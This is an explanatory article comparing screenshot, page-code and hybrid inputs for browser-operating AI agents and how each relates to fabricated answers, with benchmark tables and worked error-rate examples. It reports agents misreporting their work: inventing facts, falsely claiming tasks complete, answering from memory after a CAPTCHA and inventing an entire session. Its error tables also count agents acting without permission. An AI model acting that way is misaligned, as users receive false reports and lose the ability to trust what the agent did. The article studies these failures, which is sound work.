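# Do screenshots or page code reduce fabricated answers in web agents?

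## How web agents read a page, and what counts as a fabricated answer

A web agent is an AI system that operates a browser on someone's behalf. A person types a request, such as finding out what a coffee grinder costs and when it would arrive, and a language model opens pages, clicks, scrolls and reports back in text. Before the model receives a page, software converts it into a picture of the screen, text taken from the page's code, or both. Every conversion leaves something out, so the model writes its report from an incomplete version of the page.

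Those reports sometimes contain facts that the agent never saw on any page. Developers choose the conversion, so it matters to them whether one input produces fewer invented facts than another. It also matters to users, who usually see the answer but not what the agent read. The question is hard to settle because most experiments measure only how many tasks an agent finishes, and an agent that finishes many tasks can still invent facts.

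### From request to reported answer

Web agents share a basic design. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how websites can recognise AI visitors, describes it as a perception-action loop in which the model observes the current state of the browser, reasons about the next step, selects an action, executes it through a tool and considers the result before choosing again. In the process described in Google's *Computer use*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, the developer's application sends the model the request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click at a certain position. The application carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. This repeats until the model returns a text message instead of an action, and that message is the answer.

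Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark that runs the same tasks on six different designs of each website, write the loop down formally. The browser is in some true state *s*, which the agent never sees directly. An observation function turns *s* into an observation *o*, which may be HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot or a screenshot with numbered labels. At step *t* the model generates a response *y<sub>t</sub>* that depends on the history

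*h<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*; *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

that is, on everything it has observed so far and everything it has written so far. Software extracts an action from the response and runs it, which moves the browser to a new state. Sending a message to the user is one of the available actions.

In this notation, choosing between screenshots and page code means choosing the observation function, which maps *s* to *o*. This choice doesn't change the page and need not change the model.

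The full history quickly becomes too long for a model to handle well, so Ishmam and Marino keep only the latest observation and the model's earlier responses. If an agent reads a price at step 3 and writes its report at step 12, the page with the price is no longer in the input, and the model has only what it wrote about the price earlier. It therefore can't tell from its input whether it copied the price correctly.

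### The same button in five forms

*Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree as the three primary ways agents view a site. Two other forms, set-of-marks and hybrid input, combine these. An "Add to cart" button shows how they differ.

**HTML.** A browser holds each page as a tree of elements, the document object model or DOM, and an agent can receive that tree as HTML text. A modest version of the button might look like this:

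```html
<div class="buy-row">
  <button id="atc" class="btn btn-lg js-atc" aria-label="Add to cart">
    <svg class="icon-cart" aria-hidden="true">...</svg>
    <span class="btn-text">Add to cart</span>
  </button>
</div>
```

Models read text in tokens, fragments that average about four characters of English. By that rule of thumb, the button takes up around 50 tokens, most of them for styling and layout.

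**Accessibility tree.** Browsers also build a shorter tree for screen readers, which keeps the role, label and state of each element and drops the decoration. The same button becomes one line of perhaps ten tokens:

```
button "Add to cart" [ref_7]
```

The tag at the end is a reference. The model can ask for a click on `ref_7`, and the software finds the matching element.

On real pages the gap between the two kinds of text is wider. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a practitioner's account by the founder of a browser-agent company, gives the example of a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)". Its HTML runs to more than 100 lines of nested containers and annotations, while the accessibility tree has only two entries, a heading and a text box. At thirty characters a line, the HTML takes about 750 tokens and the tree about 50. Over a whole page, this difference explains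 why many developers give their models the tree instead of the HTML.

**Screenshot.** The button is a coloured rectangle in a picture of the viewport, the part of the page that currently fits in the window. It has no reference, so the model has to give a position. Google's tool uses a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units for this, which the application then scales to the real screen. A screenshot usually uses between several hundred and a few thousand tokens, depending on the image size and how the provider processes it. At the same image size, an almost empty page uses as many tokens as a crowded one.

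With **set-of-marks**, the software reads the DOM, works out where each clickable element is, and draws a numbered box around it on the screenshot. If a button is numbered 7, the model can answer "click 7". The model sees only the picture, but the numbers come from page code. Vardanyan reports that the method works well with a handful of elements but breaks down on dense layouts such as date pickers, where overlapping labels make the image unreadable.

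A **hybrid** agent gets both a screenshot and a text tree of the page, so the same button appears as a rectangle in one and a line in the other. The agent has to process both inputs, but it can also compare them.

### What the large developers' agents take in

Anthropic offers both approaches. Claude models that operate a browser through its *Browser use tool* can request the page's accessibility tree, its plain text, a screenshot or an enlarged crop of a screenshot. The separate computer use tool, meant for whole desktops, uses only screenshots and coordinates. Claude in Chrome, the consumer extension, reads page text and takes screenshots, according to Anthropic's help page.

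OpenAI's developer documentation similarly distinguishes a toolset that works from screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions from one that reads page text and uses the page's controls. For its GPT-6 Astra model, the company recommends a third option, code execution, in which the model writes a short script to drive the browser and receives whatever text or images the script returns. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says that both page text and screenshots can enter the model's context when Codex, the company's coding agent, uses its Chrome extension. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the company has discontinued ChatGPT Atlas, its AI browser and the subject of many earlier tests.

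Google's developer tool for Gemini runs on screenshots. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for Google's consumer agent, does not state which inputs that agent receives. Google's advice to website owners, *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready*, calls the accessibility tree the "primary data model" of agents. That may be accurate for many agents, but it does not describe one built on Google's own screenshot loop.

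For products like these, "hybrid" describes what the model can request, but a given answer may rest on much less. Anthropic advises developers to have the model read the tree before taking a screenshot because, for a typical page, the tree "often costs fewer input tokens than a screenshot". A Claude agent that finds a price in the tree may therefore answer without looking at a screenshot. With code execution, the model's own script determines what each call returns.

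The phrase "reads the page code" is similarly imprecise. Anthropic's page-reading function returns only visible elements by default, and the model must set a filter to "all" to get elements outside the viewport. Anthropic also tells developers to cut the output at 50,000 characters, roughly 12,500 tokens, and to note the cut in the text. Kang and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A text-reading agent may find a button further down the page before a screenshot agent has scrolled to it, but only if the text includes off-screen elements.

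### Two meanings of "grounding"

Writers on web agents often say that an agent is, or is not, well grounded. The word covers two different abilities.

Element grounding means matching an intended action to the right element or screen position. An agent that clicks the "Reviews" tab when it needs the "Warranty" tab has made a grounding error. Kang and colleagues use "grounding" in this sense when they describe vision-based agents as choosing actions through visual grounding. Answer support means that the pages the agent visited back up what it reports. If an agent opens the right tab, finds no warranty period there and reports "two years" anyway, its element grounding is correct but its answer is unsupported.

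The two abilities come from different outputs of the model. One is a reference or a pair of coordinates and the other is a sentence, so improving the first does not constrain the second. With references such as `ref_7`, for example, the model does not have to estimate positions. Anthropic also tells developers to return an error if the page has changed so that a reference no longer fits, and the model then reads the page again. The final message has no such safeguard, so if the model writes a price that has no basis in anything it read, the loop ends without an error.

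A sample program in OpenAI's documentation also checks the agent's action but not its answer. The agent has to open a panel on a parcel-pickup page and report the locker number and code. When it finishes, the program checks that the panel is open and stops with an error if it is not. It then prints the panel's text and, beneath it, the model's answer. The program doesn't compare the two, although a reader could easily do so.

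Better clicking helps answers indirectly, because an agent that reaches the right page has the evidence in front of it. But missed clicks can also prevent a false answer. An agent that misses the tab three times may give up and admit that it did not find the warranty.

### A product page with three facts

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a web agent for the price, delivery date and warranty terms of a coffee grinder on a shop's page. The server sends the page with a price of $219, and a script changes it to $189 after the agent's software has captured the code. The screen therefore shows $189, but the captured code still contains $219. A banner gives the delivery date, but only as part of an image file, not as text. The warranty terms are ordinary text below the visible area.

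Before the agent scrolls or reads anything a second time, it has the following evidence:

| Agent | Price | Delivery date | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot agent | $189 | Legible in the banner | None |
| Page-code agent, visible elements only | $219 | At most, that an image exists | None |
| Page-code agent, whole page | $219 | At most, that an image exists | Full text |
| Hybrid agent, reading screenshot and whole page | $189 and $219 | Legible in the banner | Full text |

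Set-of-marks puts an agent in the position of the first row, with numbered boxes added.

The screenshot agent can get all the information by scrolling. Until it does, it has no evidence about the warranty, and the screenshot may not show that there are terms further down. A page-code agent has more trouble with the delivery date, which is in an image, because scrolling does not help. If the shop gave the image a text description such as "Delivery information", the tree will contain only that phrase, which is good evidence that a delivery date exists but not of what it is. The price is a worse problem for this agent, because the code contains $219 and nothing in a single capture marks it as out of date. Capturing the code again would return $189, but the agent has no reason to do that.

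The hybrid agent has all the evidence, but that evidence includes a contradiction that neither of the other agents sees. The price it reports depends as much on the model as on its inputs.

### Naming the errors

Suppose each agent now writes its report. Several different things can go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

A **fabricated answer** is something the agent reports as fact without evidence from anything it observed. If the page-code agent reports "arrives Thursday", it has fabricated the date.

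A **misreading** is a reported fact that contradicts evidence the agent observed. For example, an agent misreads a price if it reports $139 when its screenshot shows $189.

A **misattribution** assigns a fact to the wrong item, field or source page. The page might also advertise a cheaper grinder under "Customers also bought", and an agent could read that grinder's price correctly but report it as the price of this one.

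A **false claim of completion** concerns the agent's own actions. For example, an agent asked to put the grinder in the cart reports that it has done so when the cart is still empty. Google lists "Confirming a task is done when it's not" among the mistakes that users of auto browse should expect. Detecting a false claim of completion requires checking the system itself. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through software interfaces rather than web pages, does this by comparing snapshots of the system from before and after the task.

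An **abstention** is a statement by the agent that it could not find the answer. It can cover part of a request, as when an agent gives the price but says it found no delivery date. Whether an abstention is a failure depends on the case. If the screenshot agent that never scrolled says "I could not find the warranty", the statement is honest, but the agent should have scrolled before giving up. If a page-code agent with no access to images says it could not find the delivery date, that is the best answer it can give.

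Under these definitions, whether an answer is fabricated depends on the agent's evidence for it. An agent that guesses "two-year warranty" without having seen the terms has fabricated its answer, even if the warranty does last two years. An agent also fabricates an answer if it remembers the manufacturer's usual terms from its training data and presents them as something it found on the page. But an agent that reads "ships within two days", adds two days to today's date and reports the result as the shipping deadline has not fabricated its answer, because the date follows from what it read.

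The page-code agent that reports $219 is harder to classify. It correctly read the price from an outdated capture of the page, so its answer is wrong but not invented. A stricter instruction to report only what is on the page would not prevent this error, because $219 is in the capture the agent was given. Only a fresh capture or a second kind of input would expose it. An evaluator who compares the answer with the live page could easily label it a fabrication, which is one of several ways labelling affects measured rates.

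### Two rates, and two agents

Counting fabrications requires a choice of denominator. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *A* the number that the agent answers rather than abstains from, and *F* the number of answers that contain at least one fabricated fact. Then

- fabrication rate over all tasks = *F* / *N*
- fabrication rate over answered tasks = *F* / *A*

The fabrication rate over all tasks, *F*/*N*, is the chance that a request ends in a fabricated answer. The rate over answered tasks, *F*/*A*, is the chance that an answer contains a fabrication. Multiplying the second rate by the share of tasks the agent answers gives the first: *F*/*N* = (*A*/*N*) × (*F*/*A*). One reason to report both is that an agent that always abstains has a rate of zero over all tasks and no defined rate over answered ones.

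In a hypothetical example, two agents attempt 100 answerable tasks. For simplicity, every right answer is supported by what the agent saw, and every wrong answer is either a misreading or a fabrication.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 90 | 60 |
| Right | 70 | 55 |
| Misread | 12 | 3 |
| Fabricated | 8 | 2 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Success rate | 70% | 55% |
| Fabrication rate, all tasks | 8% | 2% |
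| Fabrication rate, answered tasks | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Share of answers that are right | 77.8% | 91.7% |

Agent A succeeds more often than agent B but also fabricates more, by either measure. A benchmark that gives one point for success and zero for anything else, like Ishmam and Marino's, would rank A first by 15 points. It would give zero to each of A's eight fabrications and each of B's forty abstentions.

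Which agent is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer scores 1, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −*c*, agent A scores 70 − 20*c* and agent B scores 55 − 5*c*, so they tie at *c* = 1. A is better if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, which is plausible for someone browsing gift ideas but not for someone checking a drug dose or a contract deadline. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, B wins by 40 to 10.

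The two fabrication rates can also move in opposite directions when a developer changes an agent's input. Suppose a screenshot agent answers 60 of 100 tasks, and 3 of those answers are fabricated. After its developer adds page code, it answers 90 tasks, and 4 of those answers are fabricated. The rate over answered tasks falls from 5% to 4.4%, so each answer is slightly more trustworthy, but the rate over all tasks rises from 3% to 4% because users receive more fabricated answers.

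## What screenshot agents get wrong

A screenshot agent processes a web page in several steps before it answers. The browser draws the page, and software captures the part that fits in the window. The model's provider may then shrink the picture. An encoder divides it into patches, and the language model reads text from those patches before it picks a position to click or writes an answer. Each step can lose information, and the type of loss affects which errors the agent makes.

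### From page to picture

A screenshot shows only the viewport, so the coffee grinder's warranty terms don't appear until the agent scrolls. Scrolling doesn't reveal everything, though. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) records what a screenshot agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came second in a 2026 contest on live websites, could not see. Some charts display their values only while the cursor rests on a point. A standard dropdown menu opens in a separate popup outside the page, so its options are missing from the screenshot. On one task, the model tried such a menu nine times before giving up.

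The agent sometimes made up an answer instead of giving up. An early version answered from memory after it ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. In another task, the model invented an entire session in its first reply, including the website's responses, and submitted an answer in that same step. Neither fabrication began with a misread screenshot, so an agent that reads page code could have done the same.

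Better tools helped when the information was accessible. After Han added a hover action and corrected the agent's click positions, the agent solved four of five tasks that depended on hidden chart values, up from none.

### From picture to patches

Screenshots may shrink before the model receives them. Han's agent sent screenshots of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and a calibration test indicated that the provider's interface reduced them to about 1,440 by 810, a loss of about 44% of the pixels. At that scale, the digits in a price would shrink from 12 pixels tall to 9.

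An encoder then divides the picture into small squares and turns them into visual tokens, which the language model processes much as it processes text. Under one convention, which the agent model UI-TARS follows, each square is 28 pixels wide, so the reduced screenshot becomes roughly 51 by 29 squares, or about 1,500. Suppose a price table has rows 24 pixels apart on the original page. After the reduction they are 18 pixels apart, so each square covers parts of at least two rows. The encoder can still distinguish the rows, but they are less clearly separated than in the DOM, where each cell is its own element. Losing a digit would cause a misreading, and assigning a digit to the neighbouring row would cause a misattribution. This argument is based on geometry, and Han did not test it.

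### The same words as pixels and as tokens

Researchers can isolate the reading step by giving a model the same text twice, once as tokens and once as a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, did this with 1,500 questions, most of them multiple choice, and more than 30 models. Six of their results show how widely the models differ:

| Model | Correct, question as text | Correct, question as picture | Change in points |
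|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | −4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | −11.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | −0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | −31.0 |

Model size does not predict the loss. The largest model in the table, InternVL3.5-241B, lost nearly 14 points, while one of the smallest lost almost nothing. Small type increases the loss. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall but 7.7 when Liu and colleagues used 9-point type, and its loss nearly disappeared with larger type or standard fonts.

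*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about Wikipedia articles, supplied either as text or as screenshots. These are closer to web pages than questions on white cards. When everything was in the image, including the instruction, five of six models did worse than with text, and average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.8%. GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% to 94.0%, and to 85.5% when it received the instruction as text and the article as an image. The paper's prose reports an average gain of 5.1 points for that last arrangement, but its results table shows a loss of about 7.

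The result reversed on scientific papers, where all five models that Sun and colleagues tested answered more questions correctly from page images than from extracted text. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images. Sun and colleagues suggest this happened because the models had seen many such documents in training. Whether reading from pixels lowers accuracy, and by how much, therefore depends on the model, the layout and the task.

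The size of the loss also depends on the test set-up. GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 points on the VISTA-Bench questions without an accompanying image, but only 1.4 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam and one of VISTA-Bench's sources.

The two teams disagree about why models do worse with pictures. Sun and colleagues blame skipped reasoning more than misreading. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 93.6% to 30.7% when the problems were given as pictures instead of text. Its average response shrank from 617 characters to 32, as it stopped working through the steps. When the model first transcribed each picture and then received the transcription as text, it scored 94.8%, so it could evidently read the problems.

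Liu and colleagues attribute more of the loss to errors in reading the image. They ran questions shown as images through separate text-recognition software and gave the models the output. With the best software, the loss shrank from 6.8 points to 3.1 for one model and from 9.1 to 2.4 for another. But models also reason at length when they receive questions as text, so the improvement could come from more accurate reading, longer reasoning or both. For mathematics, Sun and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because the same model that had failed on the questions transcribed them.

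Copying a price takes little reasoning, so that problem may affect web agents less than plain reading errors do. Reading errors seem infrequent but not negligible. Sun and colleagues asked two models to transcribe text in a handwriting font, the hardest of their four renderings, and the models got between 0.9% and 6.1% of words wrong. Even at the low end, a 300-word page would contain about three errors, one of which could be in the price.

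*TokenSwap* (2026) suggests that models' difficulty with images goes beyond reading text in them. When words in a prompt were replaced with pictures of the things they name, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one picture and by around 20 with more. Control tests indicate that the extra length of image input does not explain the drop.

None of these experiments counted fabrications, and a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test may come from a misread word, a lapse in reasoning or a guess. Liu and colleagues found that 18 models lost an average of 15.2 points on questions that consisted only of pictured text and 10.5 points on questions with an accompanying image. They suggest that without other visual evidence, models fill in text they cannot read with what such text usually contains. A web agent that did this would report a typical delivery time in place of an illegible one, but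 none of these studies tested whether agents do this.

### Right decisions, wrong clicks

A screenshot agent must also turn what it has read into a position on the screen. In Han's first full run, none of 1,312 clicks landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the window. The model gave positions in a scaled-down screenshot, but the harness, the code that connects the model to the browser, treated them as positions on the full-size page. As a result, every click landed at three quarters of its intended distance from the top left corner.

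Han fixed this by shrinking each screenshot before sending it and scaling the model's coordinates back up. The agent's clicks had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and they now landed within 5 pixels of them. On 24 development tasks, successes rose from 8 to 20. That version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinate fix.

This kind of fault is easy to mistake for bad perception, because the agent clicked empty space and repeated itself, as it would have if it had misread the screen. Its harness also reported that a successful click inside an embedded frame had no effect, so the model abandoned an action that had worked. Over four submissions with the same model, the agent's contest score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100, partly because it finished more tasks before time ran out.

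Some clicks miss because the target is hard to see. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a family of screenshot agents from Microsoft locates elements correctly 92% to 94% of the time on a standard test. On high-resolution professional software, the middle-sized model's accuracy was 58.0%, rising to 66.2% when it first chose a rough area and then received an enlarged crop of that area.

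Page text offers a check that is independent of the screenshot, whereas an enlarged crop only shows the model the same pixels again. Han also let the agent fetch up to 600 characters of page text near a label before answering, to verify a value it had read from the screenshot. The agent used this tool in five of six test tasks, but the tool didn't turn any failure into a success or any success into a failure. The model often looked up short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements. Six tasks are too few to tell whether such checks catch misreadings, but they do show that the agent has to find the right text before it can compare values.

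### What earlier error counts mixed together

The first widely cited figures on hallucination in visual web agents date from 2024. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou et al.) examined 100 cases in which its agent, SeeAct, had picked the wrong element, and traced 54% to the model misinterpreting or inventing image content. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al.) labelled 21.8% of its agent's failures as hallucination.

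Neither figure measures how often agents fabricate answers. The SeeAct figure is a share of wrong element choices, so it covers element grounding but not the final answer. It also counts misinterpretation and invention together. The WebVoyager figure is a share of failed tasks, and its single hallucination category does not separate cases where the agent contradicted its evidence from cases where it had none. The WebVoyager agent also worked from screenshots with numbered labels derived from page code.

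*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer division, based on the failures of screenshot agents on Android phones. It counts an action as hallucinated if the agent prefers it to a clearly better one that it could have chosen with the information it had. Human experts with the same limited view judge which action was better, so an agent is not at fault for missing something off screen.

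The scheme divides hallucinations into perception and reasoning errors. Perception hallucinations are errors about the state of the whole screen, or about an element's existence, attributes, or relation to other elements. In one example, an agent clicks a back arrow that does not exist. Reasoning hallucinations are errors about the user's instruction, the context of earlier steps, the logic of the argument, or facts about the outside world. For example, an agent told to click the first slide tries to open the settings instead.

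The balance between perception and reasoning errors differs by model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, had more severe perception problems, which were worst for the relations between elements. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate screens, made fewer perception errors but more reasoning errors, notably ignoring the instruction.

Jin and colleagues measured overall hallucination rates on steps they had chosen because agents tend to fail on them, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Their most reliable AI judge found hallucinations in 57.5% of outputs from Qwen2.5-VL, 54.5% from a third model, GUI-Owl-7B, and 41.3% from UI-TARS. The rates also depend on the judge. A second judge put GUI-Owl-7B's rate at 39.0%.

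The scheme also classifies single actions, not reported answers, so its categories don't match misreading and fabrication. In one case, an agent needed to paste a web address that was no longer in its history, and it typed a different one. Jin and colleagues class this as fabrication from missing knowledge, but the agent took the address it typed from text on the current screen, so the error is closer to misattribution.

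### The Fara-1.5 failure tables

The most useful counts for separating misreading from invention come from Fara-1.5. Its three models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, receive up to three recent screenshots and a shortened URL, but no DOM or accessibility tree. Awadallah and colleagues added questions about images to the training data to help the models extract information from screens and "avoid hallucinations".

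Their error scheme has a category for output contradiction, in which the evidence shows one thing and the agent claims another. This includes misinterpreting page content, so it roughly matches misreading. Output fabrication means that the agent states a fact with no basis in the evidence. Two parallel categories cover claims about the agent's own actions. An AI judge went through each run and recorded every error it found, on three sets of tasks on live websites:

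| Benchmark and error | 4B | 9B | 27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebVoyager**: any hallucination | 46.8% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 22.0% |
| Output contradiction | 34.5% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 11.3% |
| Output fabrication | 18.4% | 17.5% | 15.4% | 11.5% |
| Action contradiction | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Action fabrication | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| **Online-Mind2Web**: any hallucination | 53.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% | 24.7% |
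| Output contradiction | 41.2% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 15.2% |
| Output fabrication | 19.6% | 19.4% | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| Action contradiction | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Action fabrication | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| **WebTailBench**: any hallucination | 64.7% | 64.6% | 56.5% | 28.6% |
| Output contradiction | 50.8% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 19.2% |
| Output fabrication | 21.4% | 21.9% | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| Action contradiction | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
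| Action fabrication | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The other error categories, with the models in the same order, are:

| Error category | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, such as a wrong product or value | 27.8 / 24.6 / 18.3 / 14.1% | 38.7 / 35.5 / 29.4 / 18.1% | 42.4 / 38.3 / 36.5 / 26.9% |
| Execution and strategy, mostly unfinished tasks | 71.6 / 69.1 / 66.6 / 74.6% | 82.7 / 81.8 / 79.2 / 82.4% | 82.0 / 82.9 / 78.0 / 92.7% |
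| Tool interaction, mostly missed clicks | 25.9 / 23.8 / 18.5 / 19.4% | 46.5 / 47.7 / 32.2 / 34.8% | 36.6 / 38.6 / 32.5 / 37.2% |
| Critical points, such as acting without permission | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.3% | 1.5 / 1.4 / 0.8 / 1.4% | 3.2 / 2.8 / 0.7 / 0.4% |
| Unrequested side effects | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.1% | 0.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 / 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of runs, and they add up to far more than 100% because a run with several kinds of error counts in several rows. Awadallah and colleagues do not state explicitly which runs the percentages are based on, but they are probably the runs with at least one error. The 27B model succeeded on 89.3% of WebVoyager tasks, which would be unlikely if two thirds of all its runs had execution errors.

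On that reading, 15.4% is the share of the 27B model's flawed WebVoyager runs that contain a fabrication, not *F*/*N* or *F*/*A*. The denominator also differs between models, because a better agent has fewer flawed runs. On Online-Mind2Web, the contradiction share is 41.2% for both the smallest and the largest model, but success rises from 57.3% to 72.3%, so the largest model may well have fewer contradictions per task.

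The tables support the view that Fara-1.5 misreads more often than it fabricates, if output contradictions count as misreadings. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, contradictions appear in 1.7 to 2.4 times as many runs as fabrications. On WebVoyager, both become less common as model size increases, with contradictions falling from 34.5% to 26.8% of runs and fabrications from 18.4% to 15.4%, but on WebTailBench the fabrication rate barely changes.

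GPT-5.4 shows a different pattern. On WebVoyager, its two rates are almost equal, at 11.3% and 11.5%. Across the three benchmarks, its contradiction share is 55% to 63% lower than the 27B model's, but its fabrication share is only 25% to 49% lower. So visual agents don't always misread more often than they invent, and stronger models may invent more relative to how often they misread.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because Awadallah and colleagues say that GPT-5.4's tools mirrored the actions available to Fara-1.5, but not whether screenshots were its only view of the page.

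Some of Fara-1.5's contradictions may come from errors in its own notes rather than misread screenshots, because it keeps its earlier thoughts but only the three latest screenshots. Ishmam and Marino's agents also keep their earlier thoughts and drop older observations. In addition, the scheme counts some misreadings as computational mistakes, but that category never exceeds 2.3% of runs.

Awadallah and colleagues did not run a version of Fara-1.5 that reads page code, which is the largest gap in the evidence for choosing between the two inputs. Such a version might have avoided some contradictions by receiving exact digits, but added others by reading outdated or hidden text. It could have fabricated more or less often, since an agent can invent a warranty period after failing to scroll to the terms or after failing to find them in the code.

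## What agents that read page code get wrong

An agent that reads page code receives a price as characters, so small type or a shrunken image cannot blur the digits. But it can lose the evidence for an answer at any of several steps. Software captures the code at one moment, usually converts it into a tree and often shortens it. The model then reads the resulting text, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and picks an element by its number. The code can also contain material that a person looking at the page would never see.

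### From live page to captured tree

The page code an agent receives depends on when the software captures it. *The bitter lesson for web agents*, a post by Yutori, which sells web agents and favours screenshots, gives the example of a basketball score on nba.com. The server first sends HTML with an empty placeholder for the score, and a script fetches the score a couple of hundred milliseconds later. An agent that reads only the first HTML has no evidence of the result.

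Waiting for the scripts to finish solves that problem, but the code of a loaded menu can still omit that an item is sold out. A shop that sells osmium metal cubes had sold out of the 25.4 mm size. The original HTML contained the stock count of zero in script data, but the code of the size menu in the loaded page listed the cube with no sold-out mark. ChatGPT gave the wrong answer about whether the cube was in stock, and Yutori's explanation is that it could not see the stock data. If so, ChatGPT did not misread the page, because its answer contradicted nothing it had read. Whether the answer was a fabrication depends on whether listing a size in a menu counts as evidence that the shop has it.

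Some page content never appears in the code as text. Scripts can draw a chart or map onto a canvas, an element that holds only pixels, and Yutori found that San Francisco's planning map works this way. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) points out that browsers block scripts from reading embedded parts of other websites for security reasons, although a screenshot includes them. Pop-up alerts are also missing from the standard accessibility tree, so *WebOperator* (2025) adds them as extra entries. If an alert contains an error message, an agent that never receives it could report a rejected order as placed.

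The tree also omits colours and the shapes of icons. If a shop marks unavailable sizes only by greying them out, the tree may list them like the others. The tree depends on what the site's developers wrote, so labels can be missing or wrong. Vardanyan notes that many commercial sites fall short of accessibility guidelines because their developers skipped the extra work. If a cart button has no label, the model gets a button with no name, even though a person would recognise the icon.

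Captured code can also contain too much. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to condense accessibility trees, found that the trees included elements that were not visible on screen and could list the same visible item under several tags. If a hidden panel contains last year's warranty terms, an agent can quote them accurately and still be wrong about the product. The trees also put dialogs at the same level as the page behind them, without showing which was in front, and gave positions only as coordinates, which the model had to turn into a layout.

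### How developers shorten the code

Raw page code is too long to send at every step. Yutori sampled 250 pages that its agents had visited and counted an average of 158,457 tokens per page, with a median of 82,582 and a maximum of 962,933. According to *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025), an accessibility tree is about a tenth as long, but it can still exceed tens of thousands of tokens.

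Some ways of shortening page code are nearly harmless. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a rule that deletes a piece of text only if the same words already appear in the name of the element that contains it. Other rules rely on guesses about what matters. Yutori describes a widely used script that keeps only the elements it recognises as clickable. The script missed the "Export BibTeX Citation" button on arXiv, a site for research papers, because the site's developers had built the button from a tag normally used for plain text.

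**D2Snap**, the method that Schiepanski and Piël propose, shrinks the whole tree instead of selecting elements from it. It treats each part of the page differently:

- It merges nested containers, which mostly serve layout. A parameter *k* sets how many levels to merge.
- It rewrites headings, lists and tables in Markdown, a compact text format.
- It ranks the sentences in each block of text and deletes the lowest-ranked share, *l*.
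- It deletes attributes whose importance score falls below a threshold, *m*. GPT-4o supplied the scores in advance.
- It keeps links, buttons and form fields, and removes canvases, videos and scripts.

Schiepanski and Piël tested this on 52 page states from 18 web tasks. GPT-4o had to name every element that a user would need to operate, and they averaged three runs:

| Input | Success | Average tokens |
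|---|---|---|
| Plain screenshot | 0% | 2,294 |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes and a text list of the elements | 65% | 3,754 |
| The text list alone | 63% | 1,461 |
| DOM, cut off at 8,192 tokens | 38% | 8,121 |
| D2Snap, nesting removed, all sentences kept | 67% | 7,178 |
| D2Snap, lightest setting | 73% | 24,352 |
| D2Snap with *k* = 0.6, *l* = 0.9, *m* = 0.3 | 73% | 18,943 |

The best settings beat the marked screenshot by 8 points, or about four page states. The plain screenshot scored zero because GPT-4o had to give click positions, and Schiepanski and Piël say that precise positions are impossible because the model's provider resizes the image. The zero therefore reflects GPT-4o's trouble with clicking rather than how well it read the page.

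In the last row of the table, which matters most for answers, D2Snap was set to delete nine tenths of the sentences in each block of text (*l* = 0.9), yet it tied for the best score. The test scored only the choice of elements to operate, so a method could delete most of a page's facts without lowering its score.

**Prune4Web** selects elements with a small scoring program. In the design of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune4Web*, a planner model looks at a screenshot and writes the next step, such as "find the warranty tab". A second model turns that step into keywords with weights. A program then discards everything that isn't interactive, attaches nearby text to the closest remaining element, and gives each element *e* the score

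score(*e*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* · α(*k*, *a*) · β<sub>*a*</sub>,

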